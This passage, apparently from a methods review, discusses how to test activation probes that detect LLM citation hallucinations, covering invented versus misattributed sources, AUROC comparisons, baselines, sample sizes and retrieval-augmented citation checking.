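A probe trained only on invented sources is not trained to detect misattributions. To find out what the activations contain, researchers therefore need three probes: one trained on invented sources, one on misattributions, and one on both, each alongside correct statements. They test each probe on each kind of error, always against the same correct statements, which gives six AUROCs. The difference $\Delta$ is between the two AUROCs from the same probe.

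The table below shows patterns that could appear, with made-up numbers. Each cell gives the AUROC for invented sources, then for misattributions.

| Trained on invented sources | Trained on misattributions | Trained on both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.92, 0.51 | The probes can detect only unfamiliar sources |
| 0.93, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.80 | 0.91, 0.78 | Each kind of error has its own signal |
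| 0.93, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.92, 0.79 | One probe detects unfamiliar sources, another a missing link between source and claim |
| 0.90, 0.78 | 0.86, 0.82 | 0.91, 0.82 | Both kinds of error share a signal |
| 0.93, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.60 | The misattributions concern more famous papers than the correct statements do |

The result in the top row would support, but not prove, the claim that internal signals track familiarity rather than truth. A linear probe can also fail because it had too few examples or read the wrong layer, so researchers who get this result should try more data and a more flexible classifier before concluding that the information is absent.

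In the second row, a detector trained on ordinary collections of hallucinations might miss misattributions only because those collections contain too few of them, in which case the remedy would be better training data.

The third row is easy to mistake for the fourth. A model has learned no link between a made-up paper and a BLEU score of 28.4, so a probe that detects such links will flag invented sources even if it was never trained on them. It will also flag true but obscure details of real papers, so testing it on correct statements about such details can distinguish the two explanations.

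In the bottom row, a score well below 0.5 means the probe ranks misattributions as safer than correct statements. A familiarity signal alone can't produce that result on matched pairs, so it suggests the matching has failed.

No published study has filled in this grid. The closest is an experiment in which Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse, although all its subjects were real people. Only training on unassociated errors had much effect, and mainly on those errors, so the results look most like the top row.

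Their mixed probe was trained on 1,000 errors in total, while each specialised probe was trained on 1,000 errors of one kind. Its training set therefore had fewer unassociated errors than that of the probe trained only on those, which may partly explain why AUROC on them fell from 0.93 to about 0.8. Training the mixed probe twice, once with the same total number of errors as a specialised probe and once with that number of each kind, would show how much of such a drop comes from having fewer examples.

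#### When a probe fails to transfer

If a probe scores low on an error type missing from its training data, the comparison needs a control, because probes often transfer badly for other reasons. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), detectors built from selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.783 in the field they were trained on and 0.563 in others. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. But *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a similar detector, trained on trivia, scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on another set of general questions.

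Researchers therefore need to measure, in the same experiment, how much a probe's AUROC ordinarily falls when the field changes but the type of error doesn't. They can train a probe on invented papers in computer science and test it on invented papers in medicine. If the AUROC falls by 0.10, a fall of the same size when a probe trained on invented papers is tested on misattributions in the same field would be unremarkable, while a fall of 0.40 would be good evidence that the two errors have different signals.

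Hussain and Kantarcioglu published a larger grid for their DRIFT probe, covering six collections of answers. When they trained the probe on RAGTruth and tested it on HaluBench, its AUROC was 0.31. Reversing every verdict would have given 0.69, so the probe had learned something that accompanies errors in one collection and correct answers in the other. The grid is also inconsistent with their main results. It gives 0.64 for a probe trained and tested on HaluEval, but the main result for the same test is 0.96. Cells where the training and test errors match should reproduce the main result, and if they don't, the other cells are hard to interpret.

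#### Comparing each error with its own true version

Matched statements also make it possible to measure the share of pairs in which the false version of a statement scores higher than the true version. Familiarity with the paper cannot affect this share, because both versions name the same paper.

The share of pairs ranked correctly can differ a good deal from the AUROC. A detector might raise its score slightly whenever a figure is wrong, but also give all statements about obscure papers much higher scores. It could then rank nearly every pair correctly and still have a mediocre AUROC, because many correct statements about obscure papers would outscore false ones about famous papers. This result would show that the activations contain information about truth, but the detector wouldn't be useful as it stands, since a user never sees the two versions side by side.

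### Baselines

A probe's score means little without simpler methods to compare it with. Four such methods are worth running on the same test statements, with a separate score for each kind of error.

The probability of the answer is the easiest signal to compute, but it has to come from the right tokens. For Mistral's trivia answers, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.60 by averaging over all the tokens of a reply and 0.75 by taking the lowest value among the answer tokens. Their probe scored 0.85, which is 0.25 above the first baseline and 0.10 above the second.

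Scoring statements by the source's citation count shows how well familiarity alone could detect errors. In a matched set, this score's AUROC for misattributions is 0.5 by design. It is more informative for errors that a model makes naturally, because the papers a model gets wrong may be less cited than those it gets right. Researchers should also check whether, among correct statements, the detector gives higher scores to those about less cited papers. If it does, it is responding at least partly to familiarity.

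A classifier trained only on the words of the statements shows what a reader could learn from the surface of the text. Such classifiers can be surprisingly accurate, like the one that spotted bad references using only punctuation, years and author lists. Kazei compared probes with four text-only classifiers, which saw the question but not the model's activations. On Kazei's own questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most about three percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting correct answers. On two standard question sets, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B had an advantage of 21 to 25 points, two to six times that of Qwen's probe, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another.

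The last baseline is the model's stated confidence, or P(True). On Orgad and colleagues' trivia questions, this scored 0.66 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama, well below the probes. It could do much better on the matched statements, because the model correctly gives the facts in those labelled "known" nine times out of ten when asked plainly. If a probe does no better on these facts than asking the model directly, there is little practical reason to read the activations.

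### What activations add to the output

Comparing a probe with each baseline separately doesn't show whether the probe and a baseline could work better together. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested this by combining many output-side signals and measuring how much the AUROC rose when they added activations.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two computer security tasks. In the first, described earlier, a response counts as wrong if it contains a catalogue number that does not exist. Qwen gave 8,664 usable responses to this task, 693 of them wrong. The second task had about 1,750 multiple-choice questions.

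The output side had five parts: the answer, its format, the full text, the signals from token probabilities and repeated sampling, and the prompt. A separate classifier scored each part, and another classifier combined the five scores. Li and colleagues then retrained the combining classifier with a sixth score from a probe on the activations.

| Model and task | Output side | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
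|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

For invented catalogue numbers, the activations added almost nothing to what was already visible in Qwen's responses. A probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.94, which would look impressive by itself, but a classifier given only the numbers in the responses reached 0.983.

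The same catalogue numbers could appear in both the training and test sets, which probably made the text classifier look better than it would on new numbers. Li and colleagues also divided the numbers into five blocks and tested on one block at a time. The output-side score for Qwen fell to 0.81, and the gain from activations rose to 0.029. They caution that this is a somewhat different task, because they had to recalculate the labels and activations for each block.

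The data don't really support the conclusion that activations help more with wrong choices between existing options, which resemble misattributions, than with invented numbers. The output-side score for invented numbers was so close to 1.0 that it left little room for improvement. As a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, Qwen's gain was 14% for catalogue numbers and 16% for multiple choice. Llama's gains were 14% and 24%, but the second figure falls to 17% when the output side also includes Llama's full explanation of its choice. Li and colleagues had planned a formal comparison between the tasks, but a mistake in the code meant it used the wrong scores.

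The gain also depends on how good the output-side classifier is. Removing the signals from token probabilities and repeated sampling raised the gain for Qwen on multiple choice from 0.029 to 0.257. But the combined score fell from 0.849 to 0.825, so the activations had not become more useful. Because a large gain may only mean that the baseline was weak, a fair report gives all the scores in the table above.

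How the signals are combined also affects the result. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) combined 16,384 activations with 33 output-side features in one classifier, and the AUROC fell from 0.77–0.83 to 0.75–0.79. The useful features were probably lost among thousands of noisy ones. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by first turning the activations into a single score.

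### How the mix of errors sets the pooled score

As shown earlier, for a single detector and a single group of correct statements, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error. If a share $p$ of the errors are invented sources, their AUROC has weight $p$ and the AUROC for misattributions has weight $1-p$.

Suppose the two scores are 0.93 and 0.69. These are the figures that Cheang and colleagues got for unassociated and associated errors, borrowed here for illustration. If 84% of the errors are invented sources, the pooled score is

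$$0.84 \times 0.93 + 0.16 \times 0.69 = 0.89$$

If only 20% are, it is

$$0.20 \times 0.93 + 0.80 \times 0.69 = 0.74$$

The detector is the same in both cases. If models with web search invent fewer references, detectors' pooled scores on those models' errors will tend to fall even if the detectors have not changed.

The earlier estimates for published probes worked backwards from a pooled score to a missing one, which can be imprecise even when the mix is known. With 84% invented sources and a score of 0.93 on them, a pooled score that rounds to 0.89 could mean a misattribution score from 0.65 to 0.71. If the study doesn't report the mix, the calculation is impossible. Belikova and Rykov note that benchmarks such as HaluEval record only whether an answer contains a hallucination, so different failures get the same label.

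### Errors caught at a threshold

AUROC doesn't tell a user how many errors will get through. Imagine a reference list with 1,000 entries, of which 100 are invented, 100 are real but misdescribed and 800 are correct. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a detector catches 80% of the invented entries and 25% of the misdescribed ones:

| | Entries | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 100 | 80 | 20 |
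| Misdescribed | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Correct | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 185 | 815 |

The detector raises 185 flags, of which 105 are correct. It misses 95 errors, 75 of them misdescriptions. If the user deletes every flagged entry, the share of invented entries falls from 10% to 2.5%, but the share of misdescribed ones falls only from 10% to 9%. Most of the remaining errors are therefore ones that a search would miss and only careful reading would expose.

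These recall figures are realistic for the AUROCs used above. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.69 give recalls of about 79% and 28% at this false-positive rate.

The detector would do worse on a model that searches the web. If 98% of the 200 errors were misdescriptions, the detector would raise about 132 flags, 52 of them correct, and miss 148 errors.

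Comparing two detectors' recall is fair only if they have the same false-positive rate, and using the same cut-off doesn't ensure this. At a cut-off of 0.5, Cheang and colleagues' probe for unassociated errors wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers, and their probe for associated errors wrongly flagged 32%. Researchers should set each cut-off on correct statements that are not in the test set, then report the false-positive rate they actually get, both overall and separately for famous and obscure papers. An overall rate of 10% could mean 2% for famous papers and 18% for obscure ones, and the higher rate would matter a lot to someone in a small field.

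### How many statements are enough

With $m$ errors and $n$ correct statements, a standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

With 200 statements of each kind, this gives about 0.013 for an AUROC of 0.93 and 0.026 for one of 0.69. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

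$$\sqrt{0.013^2 + 0.026^2} \approx 0.03$$

The 95% interval for $\Delta$ would then run from about 0.18 to 0.30. The true interval should be a little narrower because the two scores share the same correct statements and tend to rise and fall together. So 200 of each is plenty to show that a difference this large is not due to chance.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a detector handles both errors equally well, because the test may have been too small. Researchers who want to claim equal performance should state in advance the largest difference they would count as equal, for example 0.05, and make the claim only if the whole 95% interval for $\Delta$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If both AUROCs are 0.80 and there are 200 statements of each kind, the interval extends about 0.06 either side of the estimate, so the test would fail even if the two measured scores were identical.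 With about 800 of each, a detector with no true difference would have roughly an 80% chance of passing.

Any such margin is partly arbitrary. Li and colleagues fixed a tolerance of 0.02 for one of their checks before looking at the labels, and acknowledge having no outside evidence for that figure. One way to choose a margin is to convert it into missed errors. Under the bell-curve assumption, a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75 lowers recall at a 10% false-positive rate from about 46% to 37%. Someone who can't accept missing nine more of every hundred errors needs a margin smaller than 0.05, and therefore more statements.

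The calculations above also assume that the statements are independent, which matched statements are not. If a model knows one paper unusually well, a detector will probably do well on every statement about it. Two hundred statements about 50 papers may contain little more information than 50 statements about 50 papers. The solution is to resample whole sources:

1. Draw real papers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set. Do the same for invented papers.
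2. Include every statement about each paper, and include them twice if the paper came up twice.
3. Calculate both AUROCs and $\Delta$.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values of $\Delta$.

Li and colleagues used the same approach for their catalogue numbers. They had six responses to each prompt, so they resampled the 1,508 prompts instead of the 8,664 responses, and repeated this 20,000 times.

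Published intervals measure different kinds of variation. Cheang and colleagues' intervals describe the variation between five random divisions of the same data into training and test sets. Kazei gives the range over 30 random subsamples and says that it doesn't measure the uncertainty from having chosen these questions and not others. Resampling the sources does measure that uncertainty, but it leaves out the variation from training the probe on different data, so a thorough study would report both.

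### A checklist for reported results

1. Does the study report separate scores for invented sources and for false claims about real ones? If it gives only a pooled score, look for the mix of errors. Without the mix, the score can't support any conclusion about misattributions.
2. Did one detector produce both scores, using the same correct statements? If not, the difference may come from the detectors or the comparison group.
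3. Do the correct statements include obscure papers and little-known details? If they all concern famous papers, a familiarity detector will look like a truth detector.
4. Did the researchers read activations after the false detail appeared? If they stopped at the name or the question, a low score for misattributions says little about what the model's later activations contain.
5. Did they choose the layer, the token and the threshold without using the test set?
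6. Could the same paper, or the same invented name, appear in both training and test sets?
7. How well does a classifier do with only the text? How much do the activations add to the best combination of other signals?
8. Did the researchers check that the model knows the facts behind the misattributions? If they didn't, a low score may reflect missing knowledge and not a weak detector.
9. What share of each error does the detector catch at a stated false-positive rate?
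10. How many different sources are in the test, and do the intervals allow for several statements about the same one?
11. If the study claims equal performance on both errors, did it set a margin beforehand, and does the whole interval for the difference fall within it?
12. Does the result hold for a second model, and for errors that the model made itself?

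## Testing models that have the source text in front of them

In the cases covered so far, the model has had to write from memory. Many systems now search for documents first and put the text in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes it easier to cite sources that exist, but a model can still credit a claim to the wrong document or make claims the document doesn't support.

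*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked the citations of three open models that used search tools to answer unsolved medical questions. About 0.7% of the 4,863 citations had identifiers that led nowhere. Of those that led to a real record, 15.9% did not support the claim according to one language model acting as a judge, and 10.6% according to another. In one answer, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but the identifier it cited led to an ophthalmology study. The judges read only titles and abstracts, but a recheck of 149 citations against the full text gave a similar rate (16.1%), although people without medical expertise flagged fewer.

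Models still invent some of the web addresses they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3% to 13% of the addresses cited by ten older models and research agents had probably never existed. When three models could use a tool that tests each address, dead links fell to under 1%.

Models also seem to make more errors when they combine documents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three systems in which several models search, take notes and write a report. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In one system, a component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. Most of the errors that this system's report-writing component introduced were missing or incomplete citations, but about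 31% were claims that its inputs did not support.

### Did the answer come from the document?

When the source text is in the prompt, a familiarity signal is a weak indicator of accuracy. A model can describe an obscure paper correctly by copying from the prompt, or misdescribe a famous one by relying on memory. Knowing whether the model used the prompt or its memory is more useful.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model's answer came from memory or from the passage in front of it. They took Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply a name from each passage without seeing it. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to remember it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to copy it. A linear probe on the first token of the answer had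 an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers that saw only the text. When the researchers paired known facts with unrelated passages, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it does more than detect that a passage is present.

Relying on an irrelevant passage raised the error rate by up to about 70%, and relying on memory when the passage had the answer raised it by about 30%. But many answers from the right source were still wrong. The probe also can't identify which of several documents the model used, so it would miss a claim copied from one document and credited to another.

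Another option is to ask the model whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four models this after altering the activations each had stored while answering. Replacing or removing the document's activations never changed the model's reply about its source. Replacing the activations for the question and answer with ones from a run that had used the other source always did. The reply therefore depends on a trace left by the answering process and is not just a guess based on the text. However, the questions were very simple, such as the capital of France, and the study kept only runs in which the original reply about the source was as expected.

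A model may add a citation because a name in the question also appears in the document, without checking that the document contains the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an unrelated one. The question was the same in both runs, but copying the activations at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model seems to mark names that appear in both the document and the question. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a document discusses Uganda but never mentions its capital, a case that a test needs to include.

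### Four measurements at the citation

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, January 2026) looked for signs of a wrong citation in the activations at the citation number. It defines a citation hallucination as any citation that the cited document does not support, even if the claim is true. For example, if one document correctly gives the adult dose of a drug as 100 mg and another gives 10 mg, citing the second for "100 mg" is a hallucination.

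Each layer of a model updates a token's activations twice. Attention adds $v_{\text{attn}}$, which carries information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then adds $v_{\text{ffn}}$, which researchers associate with stored knowledge. Dassen and colleagues calculate four scores:

- Contextual alignment is the similarity between the activations at the citation and those at the document tokens that receive the most attention.
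- Attention sink use is the share of attention that goes to the first token of the prompt. The researchers take it as a sign that the model is combining information.
- Parametric force is the size of the feed-forward update, $\lVert v_{\text{ffn}} \rVert$.
- Pathway alignment shows whether the two updates point the same way. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\text{PAS} = \frac{v_{\text{attn}} \cdot v_{\text{ffn}}}{\lVert v_{\text{attn}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{ffn}} \rVert}$$

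Two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents each. The 3-billion-parameter model produced 208 correct citations and 93 wrong ones, and the 8-billion one 465 and 107. A larger Llama model supplied the labels, which agreed fairly well with people's on a sample of 100 (average kappa of 0.68). These are the AUROCs, using logistic regression for the first two rows:

| Detector | 3B model | 8B model |
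|---|---|---|
| The four scores combined | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| ReDeEP's scores | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Entropy, adjusted for length | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| P(True) | 0.481 | 0.481 |

Dassen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 37.5% over earlier methods. That figure compares their AUROC of 0.737 with ReDeEP's worst result, 0.536. Their method's lead over plain entropy is about 0.07, and with only 107 wrong citations, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. On the 8B model, two of every three flags were false alarms.

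In the 3B model, all four scores were higher for correct citations. In the 8B model, parametric force and attention sink use were also higher, but contextual alignment was inconsistent and pathway alignment was lower in the best classifier. Dassen and colleagues suggest that attention and stored knowledge reinforce each other in the smaller model and contribute different information in the larger one. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from two models, and in the 8B model's other two classifiers pathway alignment was higher for correct citations, as in the 3B model.

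The result for parametric force is more consistent, and it contradicts the view that models hallucinate because they rely too much on memory. Familiarity could again explain part of this result, since a model may cite more accurately on subjects it already knows.

### Reading a second model's activations

Obeso and colleagues found that a probe can also score text that another model wrote. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, October 2026) describes a detector designed to work only in this way. A second model, the observer, is given the documents, the question and the finished response. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the observer's activations over the response at a middle layer and trained a linear probe on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth. Because the observer needs only text, the method also works for commercial models.

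On 2,700 test responses, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer model to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the same observers whether the response contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, though this used a single untuned prompt. Averaging the best probe's score with the score from LettuceDetect, a detector trained to mark unsupported words, raised the AUROC to 0.924.

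As with ReDeEP, differences between RAGTruth's tasks inflate the pooled scores, and a rule based only on the task would score about 0.73. The best probe's AUROC is 0.859 when calculated within each task and averaged. It is also lower on responses from the stronger models in the set, at 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for GPT-3.5. Every model in the set dates from 2023. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, where differences in wording may have helped, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries.

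RAGTruth's labels show whether the supplied text as a whole supports a response, so a response could cite the wrong document for every claim and still count as fully supported.

### Misleading documents and deceptive citations

The source text can itself be wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) asked three models questions with no passage, a correct passage, or a misleading passage written by another model. On questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one, its uncertainty stayed low or fell when it read the misleading passage. It should have risen if the model had detected the conflict with what it had learned. For example, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as president, but after reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the election, it gave that name with a higher first-token score than before.

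When a question came with passages, the prompt told the models to use only those sources, so they were following instructions when they gave false answers that matched the passages. A detector of unsupported claims should not flag these answers. Zhou and colleagues also trained probes that predicted wrong answers better than most output signals did, but they tested the probes on questions without passages. The results therefore don't show whether a probe can detect errors caused by a misleading passage.

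FalseCite, a dataset by Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, tests whether a source's name has a similar effect without any text from the source. It contains about 82,000 false claims, alone or with a deceptive citation, such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998." The citation is either random or matched to the topic. The table gives the share of responses labelled as hallucinated:

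| Model | No citation | Random citation | Matched citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 64% | 61% |

GPT-4.1 assigned the labels without web access, and its accuracy on a similar task was only 75%. It sometimes marked a response as hallucinated because the citation was implausible, which could explain part of the increase and the higher rates with random citations. Mao and colleagues also clustered the models' activations, but the clusters did not clearly separate hallucinated responses from the rest.

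### Adapting the matched test

The swapped BLEU scores can be reused here. Give the model two excerpts. Document A is the results section of "Attention Is All You Need". Document B is a passage from the BERT paper that describes the Transformer but contains no translation scores. Then compare four endings to the sentence "The Transformer's best BLEU score on English-to-German translation was":

| Ending | Claim | Cited document |
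|---|---|---|
| 28.4 (Document A) | True | Supports it |
| 28.4 (Document B) | True | Doesn't mention it |
| 41.8 (Document A) | False | Gives a different figure |
| 41.8 (Document B) | False | Doesn't mention it |

The first two rows contain the same claim, so comparing them gives an AUROC for citations, with the signal read at the document's letter. Comparing the first and third gives an AUROC for claims, with the signal read at the number. Swapping the two letters in half the sets stops a detector from learning that "A" is usually right. Both excerpts mention the Transformer, so matching that name isn't enough to identify the right document. A harder version would use another translation paper as Document B, after checking that it doesn't quote the 28.4.

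Researchers should then repeat the test with only the right document, only the wrong one, and none:

- With no document, the AUROC for claims shows how much the detector gets from the model's memory. If supplying the right document doesn't raise it, the detector isn't using the text. Obscure papers are best for this comparison, because memory gives the detector little help.
- With only the wrong document, the model should answer without a citation or decline. Let it write its own answer, then record separately whether the figure is right and whether it cites the document anyway.
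- An altered copy of the right document, with the two scores swapped, separates support from truth. A detector of unsupported claims should now accept 41.8, while a detector of false claims should still flag it.

### Reading activations or checking the document

When the source text is available, a program can compare the claim with it. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that breaks each claim into parts and has more than one model judge each part. It scored 79.5 out of 100 on a standard collection of claims and documents, matching the best published system. Real papers are harder to check, and *RefVerifier* (2026) reports that an automated checker chose the correct verdict from four options for 71% of citations in eight manuscripts.

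These checkers have particular trouble with claims credited to the wrong source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in papers written by AI agents. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of 53 numbers that did not match their supposed origin, and all 19 came from the wrong source. When a simple rule-based program also accepted a number, the two were right 51 times out of 52. In *GANDR* (2026), which audits claims in legal answers, reviewers agreed with only 15 of 35 "miscited" labels, although the tool was better at identifying weak support in general.

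Rathmayr and colleagues made the only comparison here on the same responses, and activations did better than MiniCheck, which judges whether a text supports a claim. MiniCheck's AUROC was 0.66, lower than predicting from the task alone would give. But they had it judge whole responses, and it might do better on one claim at a time.

Checking citations is slower than using a probe, but it is cheap. *Understanding before verifying* estimates that comparing a citation with the full text costs about 1.1 cents, or \$110 for 10,000. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that tools for verifying references cost from a fraction of a cent for rule-based ones to several cents for language models. RefVerifier took a median of 11 minutes per paper. A grounding probe takes 0.06 to 0.2 seconds per response, so it could process 10,000 responses in 10 to 33 minutes on one graphics processor.

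At these prices, using activations to decide which citations to check saves very little. The 8B model in Dassen and colleagues' study wrote 572 citations, 107 of them wrong. At the reported precision and recall, their detector would flag about 220 citations, including about 74 of the wrong ones. Checking only the flagged citations would cost about \$2.40, instead of \$6.30 for all 572, and would miss 33 errors.

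For a paper, a legal brief or anything else that people will rely on, it makes sense to check every citation against its source and have a person review the doubtful ones. A grounding probe is more useful for a service that has a fraction of a second to decide whether to show an answer. The writing model's own activations are worth reading to find out whether it used the document at all. A model can answer from memory and attach a citation that happens to fit. The citation will pass a direct check, but the model might keep giving the old answer after someone updates the document.
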